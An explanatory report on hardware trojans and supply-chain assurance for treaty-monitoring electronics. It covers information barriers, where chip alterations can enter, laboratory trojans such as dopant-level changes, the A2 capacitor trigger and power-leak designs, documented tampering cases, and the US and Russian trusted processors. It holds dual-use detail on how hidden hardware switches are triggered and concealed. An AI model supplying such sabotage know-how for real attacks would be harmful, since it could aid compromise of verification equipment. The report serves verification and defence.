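# Hardware trojans and supply-chain assurance in treaty monitoring electronics

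## Why two parties must trust the same electronics

Treaty monitoring electronics are the detectors, processors, seals and cameras that one state uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. They serve two parties with opposed interests, and each has reason to suspect the other of tampering with them. The owner of an ordinary instrument can decide alone how far to trust it, but a treaty instrument must satisfy both parties. Nuclear weapons laboratories have studied this problem for more than three decades, chiefly for warhead inspections. It also arises in recent proposals to monitor the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

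In an inspection, a state may present a closed container and declare that it holds a nuclear warhead. The host is the party whose site or items are inspected, and the monitor is the party that inspects them. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a generic layout for such measurements. The container stands beside a germanium detector, which records gamma rays, and a set of neutron counters. The gamma rays show whether plutonium or highly enriched uranium is present and in what isotopic proportions. Combined with the neutron counts, they can also give the mass of plutonium. Because these figures could expose the host's secrets, the inspectors do not see them and may not touch the equipment. They see a green light if the item meets criteria that both sides agreed on beforehand, and a red light if it does not.

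An information barrier sits between the detectors and the light. It consists of the hardware, software and procedures that process secret measurements and release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. In this layout, the barrier also blocks outside signals that might alter the result. A watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases all data if, for instance, someone opens the cabinet while a classified item is present.

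*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that check attributes, meaning that each measured quantity must fall within an agreed range. Choosing the range is a compromise, because a narrow range reveals something about the weapon, while a wide one makes the system easier to fool with other radioactive material. A template system instead compares the item with measurements of a reference warhead, perhaps one that the monitor picked at random from a declared stockpile, and reports a match or a mismatch.

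New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and no treaty in force that year uses an information barrier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built in the laboratory from about 500 separate analog parts that distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a statistical confidence of six standard deviations.

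### The leak and the false pass

The host fears that a hidden part might store the raw measurements for the monitor to collect later, or transmit them out of the building. The monitor fears a false pass, in which the same box shows a green light for a dummy while the real warhead stays in the arsenal. The obvious fix for either problem makes the other worse. Showing the monitor all the data would settle most doubts about a false pass, but it would also reveal the host's secrets. If the data is sealed to protect those secrets, the monitor has almost nothing to check.

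Warhead inspection has always involved a tension between confirming that a weapon is authentic and protecting classified information. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo begin their history in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* with Field Test 34, a 1967 US exercise. Its results covered both how often inspectors judged a weapon's authenticity correctly and how many classified items each stage exposed to them.

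Certification gives the host confidence that equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets, while authentication gives the monitor confidence that it reports accurately and has no hidden features. According to Brotz in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, both aim to ensure that the equipment has the agreed functions and no additional ones. Showing that the agreed functions work is ordinary engineering, but nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that no others exist.

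The information barrier makes the electronics harder for an inspector to trust. An inspector who could see a full gamma-ray spectrum might notice something odd about it, but a green light offers no such clues, so a forged pass looks exactly like a genuine one. Kouzes and Fuller trace the need for authentication to this loss of detail.

On paper, the two procedures set unequal standards. The host demands total confidence that nothing leaks, whereas the usual US definition of authentication requires only "appropriate" confidence for the monitor. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, think the imbalance is smaller than it looks. Most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position will soon be the monitor at the other side's site, and either party can veto a design it does not trust. Both points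 are fair but have limits. Brotz observes that a multilateral treaty may include parties that monitor and never host, which weakens the argument from reciprocity. The veto applies to a design, so it does not protect against a unit that someone has altered from that design.

The two parties have much the same engineering requirements. MacArthur and colleagues drew up design principles for each procedure and found that most appear on both lists, including simple circuits, minimal functions, complete documentation, and components that either side can inspect. Both sides also want to keep out "black boxes", elements that one of them does not fully understand. However, the host insists that the system hold no secrets once the power is off, while the monitor, who cannot guard a machine inside a foreign weapons plant, cares more about seals and enclosures that show tampering.

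The word "authentication" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has generally applied the word to data. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines authentication measures as those that assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment. Checks on the equipment itself have other names, including vulnerability assessment, validation and authorization. The difference matters because a digital signature can show that a reading came from a certain detector and was not altered on the way, but a detector built to produce false readings would sign those too.

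### Who supplies the equipment, and who touches it last

How hard it is to authenticate or certify equipment depends on who supplies it. In most IAEA inspections, the inspectorate designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host can then certify it. With classified items, the order tends to reverse. Kouzes and Fuller thought the host would most likely supply the equipment, because this protects the host's secrets. The monitor must then authenticate a machine the host built, often with little access to it.

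Buying a commercial product does not remove the problem. Brotz classes equipment by the last party to have sole control of it, regardless of who made it. An ordinary laboratory computer that the host bought and stored until the inspection therefore counts as host-supplied.

MacArthur and colleagues recommend joint development instead. The two sides write the design together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference unit, called a golden copy. Neither side should then find anything unexpected in the design, but this cannot show that the unit used on the day of the inspection still matches the golden copy. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose a finer division, in which one party supplies a particular module of the instrument and the other has a way to trust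 it. They add that programmable devices make it harder to satisfy both parties at once.

Under any of these arrangements, one party handles the equipment last. If the host certifies a unit and the monitor then spends an hour alone with it, the certification is worthless, because an hour may be enough to add a transmitter. The monitor's authentication is just as worthless if the host then takes the unit away overnight. Each side therefore wants the final private inspection before the measurement, but only one can have it. When the item being measured is classified, the host gets that inspection, and the monitor, as Kouzes and Fuller put it, never has the last private access. The main way around this is random selection, in which the monitor chooses one unit for use and another for private study from a set that the host has already certified.

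The issue has held up negotiations. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a scheme to place surplus weapons material under international verification. They developed an attribute system with an information barrier for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues say the effort ended because political momentum faded and the parties had not settled what counted as irreversible or how to authenticate the equipment.

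### Hidden switches and the limits of testing

When the host supplies the equipment, the monitor is particularly worried about a hidden switch, a concealed feature that lets the equipment work correctly in tests but give altered results in use. The switch may be in software, a circuit or an innocent-looking accessory. Authentication also has to find unintentional design errors, but these are a lesser problem because ordinary performance testing is good at exposing them.

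In a performance test, inspectors present the instrument with sources whose contents they know and check that the right light comes on. This catches poor design, faulty manufacture and breakage, but Kouzes and Fuller state that it cannot reveal a feature that acts only on a selected condition. An ordinary fault appears whether or not anyone is testing, whereas someone who builds in a hidden feature can choose a condition that will not occur during a test.

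Repeating tests helps little. Even if the builder carelessly chose a condition that turns up by chance in one test out of a million, the probability that a thousand tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. If the condition is instead one particular 64-bit number on the circuit's inputs, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. A condition that involves a date, or several events in a fixed order, could escape even that search.

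Real inspections allow far fewer tests. The objects that a warhead system measures contain kilograms of weapons material, and every measurement takes place in the host's facility. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to think of a way to place a trusted calibration source in the system without the host knowing which source it is. They suggest using a pulse generator to feed artificial detector signals into the electronics, though this would leave the detectors untested. Systems with both an open and a secure mode have a further weakness. The open mode shows detailed results for unclassified sources, while the secure mode shows only pass or fail for classified ones. The monitor learns most from the open mode, but the inspection depends on measurements made in the secure mode.

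Such a feature in a circuit is called a hardware trojan, meaning a deliberate, concealed change that adds, removes or alters a function. *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* (Sandia, 2025) attributes concern about trojans to the complexity of chip design and the global spread of manufacturing. Engineers describe a trojan by its trigger (the condition that activates it) and its payload (what it then does). In a simple textbook case, the trigger is a rare combination of values on a few wires, and the payload flips a single output from 0 to 1.

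A hardware trojan can produce a false pass just by flipping an output. Another payload might release the stored measurements, which is what the host fears. A trojan that leaks continuously needs no trigger, so the category extends beyond hidden switches, but it excludes hidden switches that consist entirely of software.

### Where a change can enter a chip

Many organisations design, make or handle a modern chip. A study for the German cybersecurity agency Cyberagentur (2023) considers the owners of design blocks, outside design houses, foundries, assembly firms, equipment makers and end users in turn. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's point of view, covers the vendors of design blocks, design software, fabrication, testing and distribution. The stages differ in who could alter the chip and, more importantly for a treaty, in what evidence the alteration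 would leave.

Work begins with a specification, the written list of what the chip must do. Negotiators or engineers on either side could add an unnecessary function or leave a clause vague enough to allow one. Anyone who reads the text closely could find either change. Engineers then write the logic design in a hardware description language, usually with some ready-made blocks from other firms. An engineer or a block vendor could add a function here, and it would be visible in the source code if the vendor hands that over.

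Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and connections, and then turns the netlist into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. Anyone with access to the files could alter either one, as could an outside design house or the maker of the design software. They could add logic to the netlist that isn't in the code, or shapes to the layout that aren't in the netlist. Finding these additions takes what Brotz calls a functional comparison, in which the inspector works out what the circuit does. There may be no reference file to match bit for bit, because the correct output varies with the software and its settings. Brotz expects such comparisons to leave some doubt even when they find no discrepancy.

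A mask shop then makes the masks, patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto silicon, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to designs supplied by others, fabricates the chip. Staff at either could change the pattern without altering any design file. The change would appear only on the masks and in the silicon, which the design's owner may never examine. Finding it would require opening the chip and comparing its structures with the layout. X-ray imaging cannot resolve features of about 50 nanometres, and Kowitt and colleagues judge that no current inspection technique can confirm that millions of transistors at that scale contain no undeclared logic.

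Packaging seals the bare silicon in a case with external contacts. The packaging firm could add a second piece of silicon or substitute a different piece of the same size. An X-ray would probably show the addition but might miss the substitution. During board assembly, a worker could fit an additional or altered component. To help detect this, Kouzes and Fuller recommend taking photographs down to the individual board and comparing them with the documents and with a duplicate system. During shipping, anyone with custody of the parcel could swap a chip or a whole board. Broken seals or a missing identification tag would reveal the swap, but a careful copy behind an intact seal would not be visible from outside.

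A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic is configured after manufacture, so anyone who can load a new configuration file can change its circuit, even after delivery. The evidence of a change is in the file, and once both parties trust a reference ("golden") copy, they can compare the file with it exactly.

Brotz proposes that the parties follow this whole sequence and check each output against the trusted output of the previous stage. If an unwanted function gets past the review of the specification or the source code, it becomes part of the reference, and no later comparison will reveal it. A change made at the foundry does differ from the reference, but only in the physical chip, where the difference is hardest to find.

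Kowitt and colleagues avoid most of the sequence by using no digital chips. Inspectors can X-ray, dismantle or bench-test each of the roughly 500 parts, and only 15 carry the raw detector signal. The circuit is less flexible, however, because measuring something different means physically adjusting or rebuilding it. Kowitt and colleagues also concede that someone could still introduce a malicious component at the factory or in transit, and they leave rules on the parts' provenance to future work, along with the cables, power supply and detector around the circuit.

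## Trojans built in laboratories and tampering found in the field

Researchers have built hardware trojans and measured how hard they are to detect, and a few cases of tampering with equipment in use are publicly known, but the two bodies of evidence barely overlap. The laboratory trojans discussed here are changes to a chip's silicon that someone at a foundry could make. In the confirmed field cases, the attackers altered a finished machine or supplied a whole device of their own, and did not need to change a chip's design.

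### Changes that add no parts

The silicon in a transistor contains small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which determine whether a region conducts by negative or positive charge. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) asked whether a foundry could sabotage a chip by swapping the dopant type in a few transistors while leaving every wire and transistor in place. The swap can make a logic gate give the same output whatever its inputs, yet the gate looks normal in a photograph of the wiring.

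The main target was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds two secret 128-bit values and produces each random number by encrypting one with the other, which serves as the key. An outsider has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing the result. The trojan fixes the entire key and 96 bits of the other value at settings the attacker knows. The remaining 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. The attacker has to change four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 one-bit storage cells, or 896 transistors in all.

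The output still looks random because the encryption scrambles its input thoroughly, and it passed the statistical test suite published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The generator's built-in self-test would also miss the change. At each start-up, it feeds in a fixed input and reduces the output to a 32-bit checksum. Many outputs share each checksum, so an attacker who knows the test can choose frozen values that produce the expected one. Intel had left out the usual test ports because they could have undermined the generator's security, a trade-off much like the one in an information barrier.

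Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and did not manufacture the altered generator. They also assumed that inspectors could not realistically see dopants in a large chip. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that this assumption was too pessimistic. They polished a test chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the silicon and examined it with a scanning electron microscope. The beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. If a contact connects to a large conducting region, electrons flow in to replace them and the contact looks bright, while a contact on a small region stays dark. The dopants determine the size of the region, so the brightness reveals their type. An optical microscope showed hardly any difference between the same contacts.

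The test chip was made in an old 180 nm process. It used dopant changes, as the trojan does, but in a different circuit and to prevent copying. The method also destroys the chip. Telling apart all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon requires four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which implies up to about 1,200 at the higher one. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a study of electron-microscope inspection, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) still expect dopant-sensitive imaging of a whole chip to be costly and difficult.

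A cheaper defence is to keep the attacker from knowing the self-test in advance. In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) propose that the owner program a secret key into the chip after manufacture to determine the test inputs. Alternatively, a remote system could send different inputs each time. The foundry then cannot choose frozen values to match a known checksum, but neither method would expose a trojan that stays dormant throughout the test.

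### Triggers that ordinary use does not reach

The altered random number generator has no trigger and produces weak numbers whenever it is on. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a trojan that an attacker can activate at will. They attached a tiny capacitor, a component that stores charge, to a processor wire that seldom changes value in normal use. Each change adds a little charge, which then leaks away. Occasional changes leave the capacitor almost empty, but a rapid burst fills it. The trojan then flips the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the machine. Anyone who can run an ordinary program that produces the burst can take control of the processor, and the trigger resets itself afterwards.

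A2's analog design makes the trojan very small. A digital version that counted the same events took 91 standard cells, whereas A2 needs as little as one added gate and occupied less than 0.08 per cent of the chip. The usual simulations also fail to detect it. Logic simulators treat each wire as a 0 or a 1, so they do not represent charge building up, and simulators that do are too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles.

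Yang and colleagues therefore had the chip made on a 65 nm process and tested ten copies at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The attack worked on every copy at every temperature. Five benchmark programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, never set it off.

The evidence that A2 would escape other kinds of test is weaker. In simulation, the trojan delayed a signal by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a processor with a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds. It drew at most half a microwatt, while the processor drew more than 6,000 microwatts even on standby. Those margins are wide, but the researchers could not measure the trojan's power use directly. They also argue that a person with an electron microscope would overlook one extra gate among 100,000, but they did not test this.

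Yang and colleagues also had an advantage that a foundry employee would lack, because they had laid out the processor themselves and knew what each wire did. A layout sent for manufacture does not label the wires' functions. They did manage to find the control bit in an unlabelled list of components by simulating test programs, which suggests that an outsider could do the same. However, their processor was small and its design was public, and they expect but have not shown that the attack would extend to large commercial processors.

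Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) responded in *T-TER* with a way to block such additions. The designer surrounds each sensitive wire with guard wires, so an attacker must cut or move a guard wire to connect anything to the sensitive one. An electrical pulse sent down the guard wire after manufacture would reveal the damage. In their evaluation on chip layouts, this stopped A2 with an overhead of about 1 per cent. The defence depends on a trustworthy designer who knows which wires are sensitive. Two treaty parties could require it in a chip they develop together, but they could not add it to a commercial chip.

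A2's trigger would also be harder to use in a treaty instrument than in a general-purpose computer. A sealed instrument runs one agreed program, so an attacker could not simply load another to produce the burst and would have to use the instrument's inputs instead. In a warhead inspection, the host supplies the object that generates those inputs, so a host that had planted a trojan might be able to signal to it through the detector.

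### Leaks through the power supply

A circuit can leak a secret while all its outputs stay correct, because its power consumption depends on what it is doing. The second design by Becker and colleagues used dopant changes to make two gates in an encryption circuit draw extra power for certain data. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could recover the secret key from power readings. The common power-analysis attacks the researchers tried worked no better than on the unaltered circuit, so they would not have revealed the change to an evaluator. The simulated readings contained no electrical noise, which made the key easier to recover than it would be in practice.

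Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, demonstrated a leak of this type in silicon. They designed a 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits and added a trojan to each. When a circuit finishes an encryption and falls idle, its trojan draws extra current at one of four levels. Each level represents two bits of the key, so 64 readings are enough for a 128-bit key. The leak worked on all 25 chips they tested, although power consumption varied widely between chips. In the least favourable circuit, the layout software had scattered the trojan's parts, and the steps between levels were about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200, but the researchers could still tell the levels apart on any one chip.

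The trojans fitted into the gaps that every chip layout leaves between working cells, without enlarging the chip or moving the existing cells. Across the eight circuit designs the researchers studied, the additions raised the share of space in use by 1 to 14 percentage points, with the largest increases in the smallest circuits. Modifying the finished layout took an hour and 11 minutes of computing, compared with more than five hours to produce the original. Speed matters because a foundry employee would have only a short time with a customer's files. The measured time does not include finding the right place to attack, which Perez and Pagliarini say depends too much on the attacker's skill to estimate.

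Perez and Pagliarini judged that a test of the chip's outputs has effectively no chance of finding the trojan, and that a test of signal delays has little. A careful study of power use might find this version, because the extra current recurs after every encryption, but an attacker could make the extra current less frequent. Taking the chip apart would probably reveal the trojan, which is fairly large, but chip companies do not routinely do this. Perez and Pagliarini reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not submit the chips to an independent team. They also played both designer and attacker, so the experiment shows that the trojan works but not whether a real foundry employee could insert it unnoticed.

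In a treaty setting, a leak like this could help the host more than the monitor. The instrument would usually draw its power in the host's building, where the host can measure the current for as long as it likes. If the instrument signs its readings with a secret key that belongs to the monitor, the host could extract the key and sign false readings. A monitor trying to steal classified measurements this way would need access to the same power line, which the host can deny.

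### Documented tampering

From 1976, the KGB planted listening devices in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *GUNMAN Project found typewriter implants in U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (2024), the devices copied everything the staff typed and periodically transmitted it to a nearby listening post, and the operation lasted eight years. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, reports that Soviet operators could control the devices from outside the building. The transmitted data was somewhat ambiguous, so the operators used probability to reconstruct the text.

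The typewriters worked normally, and the US government began its search only after France found a similar device in an embassy teleprinter and warned it. The National Security Agency (NSA) then shipped 11 tons of equipment from the Moscow embassy to the United States for examination, in an operation named GUNMAN. The Beachwood Reporter, quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that technicians took tens of thousands of X-rays before one of them noticed a small coil of wire inside a typewriter's power switch. Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer, suspected that the coil supplied a lower voltage to something else in the machine, and he then uncovered a series of hidden modifications. The discovery came on 23 July 1984.

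Someone altered the machines after IBM had built them, probably while they were in transit or held by customs officials. The owner found the change only after receiving a tip-off and taking the equipment to its laboratory. A treaty monitor may get no tip-off and may not be able to remove the equipment. X-rays that revealed a coil of wire would also miss an altered transistor in a modern chip.

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, most of them used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. The explosions killed at least 12 people, including two children, and wounded more than 2,700. Hand-held radios exploded the next day and killed more people. Two months later, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

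In this case the attackers controlled the producer and tampered with the pagers during production. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had set up front companies to make and sell them. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm, which said it had licensed its name and had not made them. They worked normally for months with explosives hidden in their batteries. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put some of them through airport-style scanners and found nothing suspicious.

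The pagers fit the description of a hidden switch, although they did not require a trojan in a chip. They passed every test in normal use, then responded to a transmitted signal. The sellers knew who the customer was, so they could alter a whole consignment without endangering or alerting other customers. Comparing pagers from the same consignment would have shown no difference, because all of them had the same alteration.

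### Disputed and unproven cases

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA sold for military and other uses. The chip was designed by Actel, an American company that Microsemi, also American, had since bought. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* describes undocumented functions on the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming. A user with a secret key, which Skorobogatov and Woods extracted, could reach the chip's configuration despite its security settings. The backdoor was in the silicon itself, not in anything loaded onto the chip. They called it the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip.

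The paper's early draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and reports spread that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor. Skorobogatov later described these reports as rumour, but his team's own summary had encouraged them. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes the summary as describing an American military chip made in China, with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". The security researcher Robert Graham argued that the access was more likely a debugging feature the designers left in place. Microsemi replied on 31 May that the function was an internal test facility, which it disabled before shipping and which nobody could enter without the customer's own passcode. The researchers published a rebuttal.

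The location of the access supports Graham's reading. It was among the chip's test functions, which engineers normally create during logic design, so it probably originated at Actel and not at a foundry. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone intended it for covert use, and without that intent it does not count as a hardware trojan. A treaty monitor would have to reject the chip either way, because anyone who knew the key could interfere with the configuration.

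The Supermicro allegation concerns a different stage, the assembly of circuit boards. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories in China to add a tiny chip to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The magazine relied on 17 unnamed sources and wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all firmly denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021.

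The tampering Bloomberg described is technically possible, but it remains an allegation, and the lack of physical evidence counts heavily against it. An extra component on a motherboard is much easier to find than an altered transistor, since it can show up in a photograph of the board. Many companies owned these servers and had a strong reason to check them after October 2018, yet nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Proof was also a problem when Chinese officials raised suspicions about Nvidia's chips in 2025.

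### Interpreting a thin record

No foundry-inserted trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in a fielded product by late 2026. Becker and colleagues said in a 2013 presentation that nobody had found a "real" hardware trojan and that all the examples came from academia. Two years later, Dubrova and colleagues treated stories of backdoored personal computers and processors as unconfirmed. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues described the danger without citing a case from the field, and tested their ideas on a backdoor they had designed.

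Such attacks may simply be rare. A foundry employee has to work out what an unlabelled layout does and what tests the customer will run, and Becker and colleagues thought this would probably be the main obstacle in practice. An altered mask also prints the trojan permanently into thousands of chips, so any customer could discover it years later, and the foundry could lose its business. Intelligence services have had easier options than corrupting a chip factory. The KGB altered existing machines, and Israel created its own supplier.

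Trojans may also exist that nobody has found. Manufacturers test chips for defects, and few customers dismantle them to look for sabotage. Milos Prvulovic, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Communications of the ACM that most people, including security researchers, had never questioned the integrity of hardware. The tampering with the typewriters went undetected for eight years in the offices of a government that expected espionage. The tampering with the pagers became public because they exploded, but a trojan that changed one measurement in a treaty inspection might never have a visible effect. An intelligence agency that found a trojan might also keep it secret to avoid revealing what it can detect.

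The lack of publicly known trojans is stronger evidence that they are rare if trojans are likely to be found and made public. Suppose ten foundry trojans were in use and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being found and made public. The probability that none had surfaced would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 0.1 per cent. The higher figure is more plausible for extra chips on widely sold motherboards, which many owners can inspect, so the lack of finds is good evidence that such attacks are uncommon. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for altered transistors inside a chip, so the lack of finds is only weak evidence that those attacks are uncommon.

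Even a reliable estimate for commercial chips would not apply well to treaty equipment. Most commercial chips go to buyers no government has a particular reason to attack. A treaty instrument has a known purpose and user, and the state with the strongest motive to alter it may also be its supplier. Both documented cases were state operations against a chosen target, and in that respect they are closer to a warhead inspection than the ordinary chip market is.

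## The US and Russian trusted processors

In the late 1990s, nuclear weapons laboratories began designing computers specifically for information barriers. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, completed one in 1999 and called it a trusted processor. It was part of TRADS, a portable instrument that checked the mass and isotopic ratio of plutonium. Under earlier treaties, inspectors had brought their own radiation detectors. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) explains that Sandia expected future treaties to rely on equipment from the host.

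*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the version of the processor used in Sandia's next instrument, a gamma-ray template system called TRIS. Two physically identical computers share one steel case. The "red" computer receives the classified spectrum, and the "black" one runs a keypad and a four-line display. A steel plate 9.5 mm thick blocks radio signals between them, so they communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. During a classified measurement, they can exchange only whole-number codes. The black computer shows a message that the designers fixed in advance for each code from the red one. No single failure should release the spectrum.

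This division mainly protects the host. For the monitor, Sandia provided ways to check the case, the programs and the templates. An eddy-current scanner, which induces small currents in the metal and measures the response, examines the welded case in about ten minutes. The random crystal pattern in the welds identifies the unit, and the scan can reveal a drilled and repaired hole that the eye would miss. To check the programs, the inspector types in a number, which each computer combines with all its software to produce a short value called a keyed hash. An identical processor with trusted software must give the same value. Each template carries a digital signature, and the processor generates the signing key from two random numbers, one from each party, so neither can work out the key alone.

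The processor under suspicion computes the hash, which covers the software but not the chips themselves. An altered chip could in principle return the right hash and still falsify a measurement. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) identified two further gaps. The analyser that sorts detector pulses by energy sat outside the protected case, and a programmable logic chip held data that the hash did not cover. The successor system put the analyser inside the case and included the logic chip's configuration in the hash.

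### A mechanism and a channel

VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Snezhinsk, evaluated Sandia's processor and then began designing its own. Four of its engineers and Keith Tolk of Sandia, who had also worked on TRIS, described the design in *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007). In their analysis, a hidden switch requires both hardware or software in the processor that can alter a result and a hidden channel through which someone can activate it. These resemble the payload and trigger of a hardware trojan, except that a trigger can also come from inside the device.

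For software, they examine the program one processor instruction at a time to look for the altering mechanism. They believe a reviewer with complete documentation cannot miss a software switch. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can understand every instruction and still misjudge what thousands of them do together, though the reviewer can at least read the whole program. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) add that the monitor must also compile the source code independently and obtain an exact match with the installed program.

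Hardware is harder to check because the documents available to a buyer do not show how a chip's silicon is arranged. Even with such documents, nobody could quickly confirm that a chip matched them. Kryukov and colleagues therefore consider an extreme case in which every electronic component may have undocumented properties. Together, the components could form a "shadow processor" inside the legitimate one. The shadow processor would monitor the running program and adjust its results, and its parts could communicate over the ordinary wiring or by radio.

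The designers propose buying common parts from several makers on the open market and choosing chips that testers can examine in place. They concede that neither measure can rule out a shadow processor. They therefore propose assuming that one may be present and preventing anyone from activating it.

### What each measure is for

A metal housing blocks radio waves and other fields that could carry a signal to activate a trojan. It also blocks the processor's emissions, which might reveal the classified measurement, so it protects both the monitor and the host. Filters do the same for the power, grounding and signal wires. Careful circuit layout and a slow external clock reduce the emissions at their source.

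The designers rejected jamming, which would mask both leaks and activating signals with noise. Jamming would require a transmitter in or near the equipment, which inspectors would have good reason to distrust. They preferred sensors at the joints of the housing to detect opening and others inside to detect suspicious signals. If a sensor responds during a classified measurement, the hardware resets, erases its memory and cuts power to the detectors, so a stray signal would presumably end the measurement too.

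The time taken to process a measurement can give a clue to the item's isotopic composition. The processor therefore shows its result after a fixed interval, however quickly it finishes the calculation.

Other measures make the machine easier to understand. Each circuit board has only two layers of wiring, one on each side, so inspectors can follow every connection without X-rays. Separate modules handle the control panel, the calculations, the detector connections and the security sensors. Test equipment can reach each module without anyone removing the others. This access requires a housing that opens in sections, which makes shielding harder, so the designers added spring contacts and conductive gaskets at the joints. Sandia had instead used a welded case, which shields well and shows tampering but keeps inspectors out.

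The institute wrote all of the software, which consists of a small control program and the analysis routines and runs without an operating system. It is in assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one processor command. The source code therefore has only one possible translation into machine code, which makes the two easy to compare.

The processor also has an open mode and a secure closed mode. In open mode, an attached computer shows the detailed results, and inspectors can test the tamper sensors without triggering a reset. In closed mode, the link to the computer is blocked and tampering triggers a reset. Every change of mode forces a hardware reset, so nobody can secretly return the processor to open mode with classified data in its memory.

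Open mode also allows boundary-scan testing through the JTAG port, which sets and reads the signals at a chip's contacts while the chip stays on its board. This can confirm that the connections are correct, but it gives little information about the logic inside. The port is also another way into the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods found the undocumented functions of the ProASIC3 through a JTAG port, so a treaty instrument would need to disable its own port during classified measurements.

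### Choosing the chip

Kryukov and colleagues compared several kinds of hardware that could perform at least 100 million calculations per second. They ruled out PC-104 boards, the compact commercial computers that Sandia had used in TRIS, because these boards have several layers of wiring, their main chips have contacts hidden underneath, and they need an operating system. Six years earlier, Geelhood and colleagues had judged PC-104 boards much easier to inspect than desktop or laptop computers, so VNIITF applied a stricter standard.

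Programmable logic met the requirements best. The designers could describe both hardware and software in open source code and load them from the same medium, which simplifies checking. The only stated drawback was that VNIITF would need a long time to develop the processor core itself.

A digital signal processor, a chip specialised for rapid calculations on measured data, was the quicker alternative. Kryukov and colleagues preferred it to a general-purpose microprocessor, which needs extra chips to manage memory and connections. A signal processor has its own timers and ports and enough internal memory to hold the sensitive results, and some models can erase that memory on an external signal without running a program. It is still a commercial chip whose silicon the parties cannot read, so using one reduces the amount of suspect hardware but does not rule out a shadow processor.

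### Triggers that pass the shield

If outside signals are blocked, a hidden mechanism controlled by radio stays either off, where it does no harm, or on, where it distorts measurements of reference sources and ordinary tests can catch it. Shielding and testing together therefore defeat any switch that depends on a radio signal, provided that the shield works and stays intact.

Some triggers use inputs that the instrument must accept, so they do not need a hidden channel. Geelhood and colleagues warn that the timing of button presses, the value of a bar code or the weight of a canister could activate a switch. A shield has no effect on these. Fewer inputs and a simple control panel reduce the danger, but the instrument needs some inputs to measure anything.

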